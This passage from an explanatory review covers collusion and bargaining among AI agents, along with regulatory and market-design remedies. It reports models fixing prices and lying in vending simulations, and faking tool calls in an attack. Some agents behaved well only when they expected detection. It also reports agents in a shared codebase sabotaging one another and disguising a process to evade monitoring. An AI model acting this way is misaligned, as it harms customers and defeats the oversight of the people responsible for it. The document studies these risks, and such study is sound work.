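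Training also changed the agents' private notes. After hearing that a rejection was wrong, untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases and trained agents in 32%. Training had a larger effect on what agents did after writing such a note, which led to an unsupported acceptance in the next episode 72% of the time before training and 9% after. In one sequence, the untrained agent decided to read the demand for a complete log as a demand for sufficient evidence. At the same point, the trained agent planned to request the log in exact pieces that it could join.

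The notes are a poorer warning sign after training, because trained agents don't act on about nine in ten of the relaxing notes they write. The agents haven't necessarily learned to hide their reasoning. PROVE rewards a note according to the verdict that follows it, not its wording, so agents have no direct reason to write innocent-looking notes. But Anderson warns that pressure to evade monitors can also arise indirectly, and Luo and colleagues' keyword count of the notes couldn't rule that out.

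### Insisting on evidence and reading it

Training was less effective at getting agents to catch bad work, which is the rule's purpose. Across both channels, the share of faulty work that agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. Most of that gain came from the narrow channel, where an agent can catch every fault by rejecting everything. The published percentages imply that trained agents accepted only 1 of 26 faulty answers there. With the wide channel, they accepted 15 of 28, compared with 18 of 26 before training, and in 7 of those 15 cases the complete log had arrived. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the agents learned to insist on evidence more than to examine it.

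The weakest result in the table also comes from the wide channel, where trained agents accepted without the log in 66 of 200 verdicts (33.0%). The figure is this high partly because the check is strict. In 24 of the 66 verdicts, the agent had received a complete log in a slightly different format, and in another 18 it had received at least 90% of the log. In the remaining 24, or 12% of all 200 verdicts, the agent accepted with a clearly incomplete log although it could have asked for the rest.

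These results come from one game and one 27-billion-parameter model. The ten test sequences use the same three kinds of task as the training sequences. The trained model colluded less than any of the ten models in the original study, but those models had not been trained on the game.

The method also needs evidence that a program can check. For example, a program can check that an agent approves code only after its tests pass, but not that it accepts only convincing arguments. Agents must also be unable to tamper with the check. Luo and colleagues point out that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and suggest signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

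Price-fixing is harder to fit into this scheme, because there is no missing document to show that a high price is collusive. In a simulated market, a trainer who knows costs and demand could calculate the competitive price and reward agents for staying near it. Someone training an agent for a real shop would rarely know enough to do that, and would have little reason to try, because the shop's owner profits from a cartel. A company whose agents approve each other's faulty work, by contrast, loses by it and so has a motive to train the habit away. Luo and colleagues cite one recent attempt to reduce collusion among language-model pricing agents (Garra, 2026) and class it with methods that change payoffs without changing the model.

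### Cartels among vending machines

Training for commercial success can make collusion more likely. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business. The model finds its own suppliers, sets its own prices, and is scored on the money in its account at the end. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which leads to price wars.

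Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, organised a cartel. Inc. quotes an email in which the model told a rival that it and another seller were "aligning on $2.50 for standard items" and $3.00 for water, and invited the rival to do the same. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself. Andon Labs found similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including false claims to have paid refunds.

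Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misbehaviour, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, reports that deception had disappeared but price-fixing had only become less frequent. Anderson's claim that lying, cartels and refused refunds all disappeared once Anthropic had removed the training is therefore too strong for cartels. In one game, Opus 4.8 reasoned about whether a rival could report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not forbid the deal, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened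 sellers with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

Opus 4.8 was much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Removing the training probably explains only part of this decline. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 earned much more when it reasoned less before acting, possibly because long reasoning filled its working memory, which made it summarise more often and lose information.

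Anthropic's explanation fits the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the two models differ in other ways, and the system card includes no comparison in which only this training changes. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to collude. In five Arena games, though, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them.

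Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than twice as high. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Claude Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and afterwards proposed price floors and a division of products, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while its GPT rival broke two.

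Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported no collusion by any of the three models, although all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, invented price histories.

| Claude model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes, more often than Opus 4.8 | Yes |
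| Opus 5 | Yes, with many broken truces | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | None in four Arena games | Yes |

Opus 4.8 fixed prices without deceiving anyone, as far as Andon Labs could find, while Opus 5.5 deceived others but didn't fix prices. Since one fault can occur without the other, developers who train one away shouldn't assume they have removed both. Opus 5.5 might still join a cartel if asked, because the rivals changed between tests and it may not have had a willing partner.

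GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games in September without colluding, and finished with $10,530 on average, about $2,400 more than Opus 5.5. But it kept goods it had not paid for, so its results don't show that a model can be both honest and successful.

### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

The reasons a model gives for refusing to collude may matter as much as how often it refuses. When the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down a cartel, it wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 turned one down because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 generally refused out of fear of the consequences. If so, it may collude where it expects no one to notice. Fable 5 would lie and fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that Fable 5 decides what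 to refuse based on how easily others could detect the act, but warns against reading too much into one test.

The models often realise that they are in a simulation. That may make them behave worse than they would in a real market, because no real customer pays the high price. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. It may also make them more careful. In November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. The model suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed only small orders and bargained weakly. If cartels seem to disappear from the Arena after training, this may therefore be because the training made the model better at recognising the Arena.

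### Training agents to take orders from other agents

Companies also train models to work as subagents, which each do one part of a job that a lead agent has divided up. A model rewarded for doing what another agent asks may come to treat any agent's request as a reason to act. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. He considers it still an open question how readily agents will give up their own task for one that a group assigns them.

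In METR's sample of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack, a quarter cited an assignment from another agent, which gives OpenAI's view some support. But nearly all of them cited the scorer, so deference can't fully explain the attack. To measure how much deference contributed, OpenAI could train the same model with and without subagent tasks and give both versions access to a board where other agents hand out work. Anderson would find it less worrying if subagent training explained most of the behaviour, because the alternative is that agents learned to band together as a general way of getting things done. Developers can change one kind of training more easily than they can remove a strategy that helps with many tasks.

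Subagent training may also produce shorthand that people find hard to read, because agents that work under a limit on messages or text have a reason to write to each other as briefly as possible. Anderson expects that agents rewarded for their apparent individual contributions to a team will exaggerate their own part and conceal their methods so that teammates can't take the credit. He doubts that using a second model to grade the agents would be enough to stop this behaviour, because as long as it earns a high reward, agents have a reason to do it less visibly.

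### Learning rules that anticipate the partner's learning

Older research tried to train agents to cooperate by changing how they learn from each other. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its strategy as if its partner's strategy were fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma this favours defection, because defecting earns a higher reward whichever choice the partner makes. Under opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns.

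Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' strategies and V₁ the first agent's payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Their learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the predicted next change in the partner's strategy. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner takes into account that exploiting its partner now will teach the partner to defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners mostly learned to defect, while pairs of these learners mostly learned something like tit for tat, in which each agent cooperates if the other did so in the previous round.

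The original method required an agent to know or estimate how its partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement by having the agent go through its partner's complete training many times and learn from experience how to influence what the partner learns. Two such agents could cooperate, but one such agent could also exploit an ordinary learner.

Opponent shaping is therefore a doubtful remedy for collusion. The two shops face the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, and sellers that learned tit for tat would keep their prices high. The method helps agents reach whatever outcome serves the players in the game, who don't include the customers.

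## Rules, penalties and market design that make collusion unprofitable

Only the company that trains an agent can train it not to collude. A regulator or the operator of an online marketplace can instead raise the penalties for collusion, pay agents to report it, or change what sellers and buyers see.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-seller table, collusion raises each seller's profit from 4 to 6 a round, a gain of 2. If an inspector catches colluding sellers in 10% of rounds, the penalty for each seller must exceed 2/0.1 = 20 to outweigh the gain. *Institutional AI* gives the general condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for a round.

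Making sellers compensate their customers would not be enough. Customers lose 8 a round when both prices are high. If each seller had to repay all of that whenever the inspector caught it, it would pay an average of only 0.8 a round. The penalty also has to grow with the time between inspections. If the inspector comes once a year, with the same 10% chance of noticing, the penalty must be more than 7,300 to outweigh 365 daily gains.

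A somewhat smaller penalty can still break a cartel, because each seller is also tempted to undercut the other. If only sellers that charge the high price risk the penalty, colluding earns 6 − pS a round, and the discount factor needed to keep prices high rises from 1/3 to (1 + pS)/3. The penalty must then be just above 5 to deter a seller with γ = 0.5, but just above 18.5 at γ = 0.95, the value in most of the pricing experiments. Deterring patient software therefore takes nearly the full penalty.

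These calculations assume that an agent has an accurate estimate of its chance of being caught, treats the penalty as certain to follow and chooses the option with the highest average payoff. A Q-learning seller learns about a penalty only by incurring one, and may have stopped experimenting by then. A language model can read about the penalty in advance but may not act on it. In Cahyono's experiment, two of three models kept approving unchecked work after a penalty had made each approval a losing choice. A fine may still work because the agent's owner pays real money and can replace an agent that keeps incurring fines.

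### Fining agents that their owners can copy

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the measures people use against cartels into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and ask how each would apply to AI agents. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments of its own.

Sanctions seem the easiest to transfer to AI agents. An operator can lower an agent's reward, take away its tools or its access to other agents, or exclude it from the market. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), who penalised Q-learning sellers during training whenever their prices rose above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But as with other training against collusion, a seller's owner would have little reason to add such a penalty.

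The bigger problem is that an owner can give a banned agent a new identity. In 2022 the World Bank barred the contractor Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years for collusion and fraud. If an AI agent received a similar ban, its owner could restart it with a clean record, or change its weights by 1% and call it a new model. A sanction therefore has to fall on something the owner can't easily replace, such as money or a registered company. It also has to fall on the right party, and an investigator may be unable to tell which agent, or which stage of its training, produced the high price.

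*Institutional AI* tested fines on language models in a two-product Cournot market, where two firms can collude by making one product each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second added a written ban on collusion and market division to the firms' prompts.

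In the third condition, a program checked the public record every round for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product. A second program moved offenders up a published ladder of penalties, from a warning to fines to a temporary suspension. Fines started at 35% of the round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm could move back down the ladder by going some rounds without these signs. Every round, the firm's prompt included its current standing and how to improve it.

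| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (share of runs) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (share of runs) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The score measures how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more concentrated each product's output was, than in a competitive market. The written ban lowered the score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

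The fines were large enough to deter a firm that calculated its expected profit. The study copies a market first described by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete on both products, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800, so collusion adds about 356. The lowest fine would take 630 of that 1,800, and the highest would take all of it. Collusion is therefore unprofitable if it draws the lowest fine more than 56% of the time, or the highest more than 20% of the time.

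The threat of penalties alone did not make the firms comply, however. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. In theory, firms never have to pay a penalty that is fully credible and large enough, but these agents seem to have learned partly from paying fines.

One weakness of this result is that the researchers scored collusion by specialisation and concentration, the same two measures the program used to fine firms. A firm that made a little of each product to avoid a fine would score as less collusive even if customers paid as much as before. Profits fell by 16%, but some of that may be the fines themselves. Customers' prices would show whether the firms colluded less, but the main results don't include them. The notices also told firms what the program was looking for, so testing another group that received notices without fines would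 show how much the fines mattered.

### Paying the first agent to confess

Cartel members depend on each other's silence, so a regulator can try to break that silence by waiving the fine of a member that confesses. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, one member, MAN, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Members know that another may confess first, so none can safely rely on the rest.

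*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for embodied agents, which control robots or vehicles. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins the system and gets it back if it leaves with a clean record. The first colluder to report a planned collusion collects the others' deposits. It must put down a further deposit to file the report, and it loses that deposit if the report proves false. Encryption hides its identity so that the others can't retaliate.

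A reporter in a group of n colluders collects n − 1 deposits. In the worst case, the colluders take all M tasks and share them equally, so each earns M/n times the profit u on one task. Reporting then pays at least as much as colluding if each deposit is at least Mu/(n(n − 1)). Smaller groups are harder to break up because they require larger deposits, with a minimum of Mu/2 each for two colluders compared with Mu/20 for five.

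Liu and colleagues simulated ten language-model agents that chose tasks worth 100 each from a shared pool. Two to five of them could collude by taking turns to hoard tasks or by physically blocking the others. With no deposit and the models' randomness set to zero, the collusion rate was 100%. A deposit of 1,000 reduced the rate to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a deposit of 2,000 did so for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the models' choices were more random, deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 were required to bring the rate close to zero for every model.

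Anonymity and the reward for reporting both mattered. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. When Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the reward, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time with a deposit of 4,000.

These deposits were much smaller than the formula requires, so the experiment didn't test the guarantee. With 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, Mu/2 could be as high as 50,000. The formula is very cautious because it assumes that colluders take every task and that a reporter earns nothing more from its own work. The experiment showed that these models respond to moderate deposits, but other models may not.

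Liu and colleagues also report that the group's output returned to normal under their scheme. Those simulations had a built-in whistleblower, so they show the effect of a report but not whether an agent would choose to make one. The scheme also still requires detection, because the system's manager has to verify each report by watching whether the accused agents do what it predicted. In a small physical test without deposits, a robot arm offered a robot car a share of its profits to block a second arm. The car then began taking bids from both arms, so either arm would have had a specific plan to report.

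The two shops could also pay deposits, and a shop that confessed to colluding could claim its rival's. At γ = 0.95, colluding forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 more to each shop than competing forever, so a shop would gain by confessing if the deposit exceeded 40. But if the agents reached the high price by trial and error, they would have no plan to disclose and perhaps no sign that they were colluding.

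Idowu and colleagues describe a rule proposed by Banerjee (2023) that treats a price cut as a confession of collusion. A regulator promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. If sellers believe the promise, the threat of punishment no longer deters them, each wants to cut first, and the regulator never has to pay. In practice, a rival that matches a price cut may be competing, so the regulator would have to distinguish competition from punishment before paying. Sellers might also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the money.

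Leniency for agents that report collusion depends on the colluders having separate interests and memories. If one owner runs both agents, a reward for reporting the other only moves money between the owner's accounts. A restarted agent may have no record of the collusion to report. Restarting an agent doesn't recover a deposit its owner has already paid, so a deposit is harder to escape than a ban.

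### Hiding prices and steering buyers

Auctioneers often prefer sealed bids to open ones because sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without their noticing at once. Hiding price cuts can also undermine collusion between pricing agents, but agents with γ = 0.95 are so patient that collusion between the two shops becomes impossible only when rivals notice fewer than 3% of cuts. Few marketplaces could hide prices that well from sellers while still showing them to buyers.

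A marketplace can also change who the sellers are. Before 2012, the three French mobile operators avoided cheap plans, and launched low-cost brands only when a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market. Adding new software agents costs much less than building a phone network, so the ease of copying agents helps the regulator here. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing agents built on different models. The evidence for this is less consistent, because mixed pairs in the Cournot experiment colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

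A more promising method is to control which offers buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). In the two-seller table, a seller that undercuts its rival earns 7 and leaves the rival 1. If the platform showed buyers only the cheaper offer, the undercutter would take that 1 as well and earn 8. The discount factor needed for collusion would rise from 1/3 to (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 1/2. Patient agents would still easily meet that threshold.

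Suppose instead that the platform shows only the seller that cut its price first, for as long as that price stays low, even after the rival matches it. That seller earns 8 in every later round. Its rival can't punish it, so undercutting earns more than the 6 from collusion, however patient the sellers are. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found that the platform may need rules of this kind, which depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stop the algorithms from taking turns as the favoured seller and sharing the profits.

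Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a platform's rule for choosing which offers to promote, while the sellers were also learning. They found rules that prevented collusion and continued to work with sellers whose costs or behavior differed from those in training.

Steering works even if owners copy or restart their agents, because the platform responds to prices and doesn't need to know who set them. But it depends on the platform wanting low prices. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more from the extra sales at lower prices, or it may earn more when prices are higher. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on a worse possibility, in which platforms and sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

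### Requiring pricing algorithms to have no regret

Monitoring should in principle be easier with agents than with people, since an operator can log every message and action. But it is hard to know what to compare the logs with. Two agents built on the same model may choose the same price without coordinating, and in a new market nobody may know what the competitive price would be. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline, Long and Zhang, proposes a test that avoids both problems. It checks, for each seller separately, whether the seller did the best it could against its rivals' prices.

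The test measures regret, the gap between what the seller earned and what it would have earned by charging different prices against the same rival prices. In the simplest version, the alternative is the best single price, charged in every round. An algorithm has no regret if the average gap per round shrinks towards zero over time. Hartline, Long and Zhang use a stricter version called calibrated regret, or swap regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor looks only at the rounds with that price and checks whether a different price would have earned more in those rounds.

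An example shows why the stricter version matters. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers take the cheaper offer and will pay up to $1. Each day both sellers charge the same price, drawn from a shared lottery. The chance that the price is p or more is 0.37/p, for p from $0.37 to $1. Buyers pay $0.74 on average, and each seller earns half of that, $0.37. If one seller had instead charged a fixed price p below $1 every day, it would have been the cheaper seller on a fraction 0.37/p of days and earned an average of p × 0.37/p = $0.37, the same as it earned with the lottery.

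Both sellers therefore pass the simple test, although their prices are far above cost. They fail the stricter test because on days when both charged $0.80, a seller charging $0.79 would have won all the buyers instead of half. Nadav and Piliouras (2010) showed that such high-price outcomes can pass the simple test, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024). If all sellers pass the stricter test, average prices approach the competitive level.

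Arunachaleswaran and colleagues then found that if only one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, a second seller can obtain near-monopoly prices without making threats or even looking at its rival's prices.

For example, suppose the second seller draws every price from the same lottery, while the first learns from experience. Any price between $0.37 and $1 earns the first seller about $0.37 a day. A slight adjustment to the lottery makes a price just under $1 the most profitable, so the first seller learns to charge that. It then makes the sale on the 37% of days when the second seller charges $1. The second seller is cheaper and makes the sale on the other days. Each earns about $0.37 a day on average. Buyers again pay $0.74 on average, which matches the 2/e that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically.

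If one seller uses a learning algorithm with no swap regret, the other can set its prices by a lottery chosen so that neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm. The resulting high prices challenge a common view among economists that such prices come either from threats or from a failure to pursue profit well. A law that banned only threatening algorithms would allow both sellers' algorithms.

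An audit of both sellers would still catch them. Against a rival that always charges almost $1, the second seller could have earned nearly $1 a day by charging slightly less, so its regret is large. The counter-result is therefore a reason to test every seller in a market, not just the largest. It also makes the audit look odd, because the seller that undercut its rival on most days fails for undercutting by more than it needed to.

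One no-regret seller can break up a cartel that relies on threats, but it may not bring prices down if its rival has adapted to it. Cahyono cites a 2025 paper by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan as showing that a single participant of this kind can break up a cartel. The two-seller table shows why this is possible. Whatever the rival charges, the low price earns more than the high price, by 1 or by 3. A no-regret seller therefore ends up charging the low price almost all the time, whatever its rival threatens, and the rival does best to charge it too. But in a market with many prices, the best price depends on what the rival charges, and a rival that knows it faces a learner can lead it to raise its price.

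The audit also has practical limits. Regret depends on the seller's costs, since a price that is too high for a low-cost producer may be right for a high-cost one. The original method worked only for algorithms that tried every price from time to time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxed this requirement with a method that calculates the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data and passes a seller only if that value is low. The paper also showed that an opponent can push a seller that passes only the simple test towards high prices.

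Sellers can fail a regret test without having coordinated with anyone. The Q-learning sellers that stopped experimenting before they found profitable price cuts would probably have large regret too. Catching them helps customers, but whether their behavior counts as collusion is a separate question. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Hartline has since argued that some high prices are better understood as one firm's failure to compete.

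### When no one has agreed to anything

Governance measures, the last kind on Idowu and colleagues' list, are meant to make collusion harder to arrange and easier to prove. Firms that bid for public contracts may have to certify that they haven't consulted their competitors, and can be prosecuted for perjury if they have. But the owner of a pricing agent could sign honestly without knowing that the agent was colluding.

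Other measures transfer better. A company can bar the team that tunes its agents for profit from also setting the threshold for detecting collusion. It can also let a person suspend the agents, although that person may have to act on thousands of decisions an hour. If the agents collude, responsibility might lie with the developer of the model, the firm that deployed it or the platform where it traded.

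Under competition law, whether collusion is illegal depends mostly on whether the firms agreed to it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they don't treat matching prices alone as proof of one, even when each firm knowingly follows the others. European Union law likewise requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". Two shops whose agents arrive at high prices by watching each other's prices therefore probably break neither law.

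Agents that agree on price floors in messages, as Anthropic's did in its pricing game, at least leave a record of an agreement. A court would still have to decide whether their owners, who had only asked for profit, had also made an agreement. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that a court might treat an algorithm that punishes price cuts as a threat communicated to rivals, because deploying it commits the firm to respond in a certain way.

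Recent state laws deal mainly with software that competitors share. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff need only show that an agreement is plausible, without presenting facts that tend to rule out independent action. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords.

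These laws could cover two shops that buy the same pricing service, although in California someone would still have to show an agreement or coercion. They don't cover shops whose separate agents learn to keep prices high. A no-regret requirement could cover those shops, because it applies to each seller's own conduct. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest it could serve as a per se rule, meaning that a violation would be illegal in itself and a regulator would not have to prove an agreement or its effect on the market. However, a firm could then break the law by pricing badly on its own.

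## Why bargaining between agents breaks down, and how to make failure cheaper

Rules against collusion are meant to stop agents from agreeing when they should compete. In other settings, people want their agents to agree, and the harm comes when they don't. Two agents may both prefer any of several deals to no deal, yet each may hold out for a different one until they lose them all.

### The bargaining problem

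Suppose companies A and B share a loading bay, and each leaves its bookings to an agent. Each agent either insists on the early slot or yields. If both insist, neither truck unloads. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which a driver can throw out the steering wheel. An agent should yield if it expects the other to insist, and insist if it expects the other to yield. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each agent insists half the time, so they clash a quarter of the time. If the other agent insists half the time, insisting earns (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 on average and yielding earns (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so neither agent gains by changing.

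A bargaining problem consists of the agreements the parties could reach and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach none. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is a party's payoff from the agreement and d is its payoff at the disagreement point. At the loading bay, d is 0 for both companies. The product is 3 × 1 = 3 if one company gets its way and 2 × 2 = 4 if both yield, so the Nash solution is for both to yield.

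If A could rent another bay worth 1 to it, the Nash solution would give A 2.5 and B 1.5. The companies could reach those averages by giving A the early slot half the time and sharing otherwise. A better fallback gets A a better deal, so A's agent has a reason to claim a fallback it doesn't have.

### How agents miss a deal that both want

Private information can lead agents to reject every possible deal. In Clifton's model of a dispute, a party that fights expects pd − c, where p is its chance of winning, d is the value of the prize and c is the cost of fighting. Suppose two companies' agents dispute a contract worth 10, and going to court costs each side 1. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 from court, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 4. But if each has seen evidence that makes it 70% confident of winning, each expects 6,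 and no split of 10 gives both that much. At least one of them is too confident. Sharing the evidence would help, but each side gains by overstating its case, so neither can trust what the other reports.

Agents can also agree on a deal but not trust each other to keep it. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear disarmament. Both sides prefer a world with fewer warheads, but neither wants to dismantle most of its own before the other has started. Without a way to bind the other side, each keeps its weapons.

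Being able to commit doesn't solve the problem if both sides commit too early. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people who each send an AI assistant to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

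The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Each person expects the other to send a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. The best reply is a program that always insists, so both people send one and never meet, although even the third slot would be better for both than not meeting. Reading the code doesn't help because each person has to choose a program before seeing the other's.

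### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents may fail to agree even when both are trying to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two people choosing a concert. If both go to hear Bach, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both go to hear Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0.

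Maximising the total payoff means choosing Bach, which gives 5 rather than 4. Doing the most for the worse-off person means choosing Stravinsky, which gives that person 2 rather than 1. The Nash solution is to toss a fair coin, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. None of these rules favours a person because of who they are, but they disagree when the parties' positions differ. At the loading bay, where the two companies are in the same position, an average of 2 each satisfies all three rules.

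Stastny and colleagues tested how much this matters for agents that learn separately. They used two methods, the opponent-shaping method of Foerster and colleagues, described earlier, and a form of tit for tat. The second aims for the best outcome under a chosen fairness rule and punishes a partner that departs from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the concert game and a grid game where agents collect coins of unequal value, separately trained agents that followed the same fairness rule did a little worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different rules did much worse.

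The opponent-shaping agents had no built-in fairness rule, but they still settled on different concerts in different training runs and failed when the researchers paired agents from different runs. In the coin game, some tit-for-tat agents treated partners that followed a different fairness rule as cheaters and punished them.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable rules instead of one. An agent picks again from its set if its partner seems to be following a different fair rule, and punishes only real defection. In the concert game, pairs of agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

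But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts two rules and its partner accepts only the one that favors the partner, they will follow the partner's rule. Each principal therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents with different rules are back at 0. In these small games, every agent knew the other's payoffs. Agents with private information would probably find it even harder to tell whether a partner is greedy or has a different idea of fairness.

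### Three agents and one backend

In an August 2026 experiment with a shared codebase, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several Claude models.

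The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. With every model tested, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and killing the others' processes, and planted harmful code that appeared to come from another agent. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

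In some episodes one agent won by locking the others out, and in others all but one gave up. The agents could also reach a truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Many then apologised in notes left in the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

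The 98% figure covers only how episodes ended. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating. Each model also faced only copies of itself, so Mythos 5 might do worse against a model that never backs down, as the flexible agents did in the experiments on fairness.

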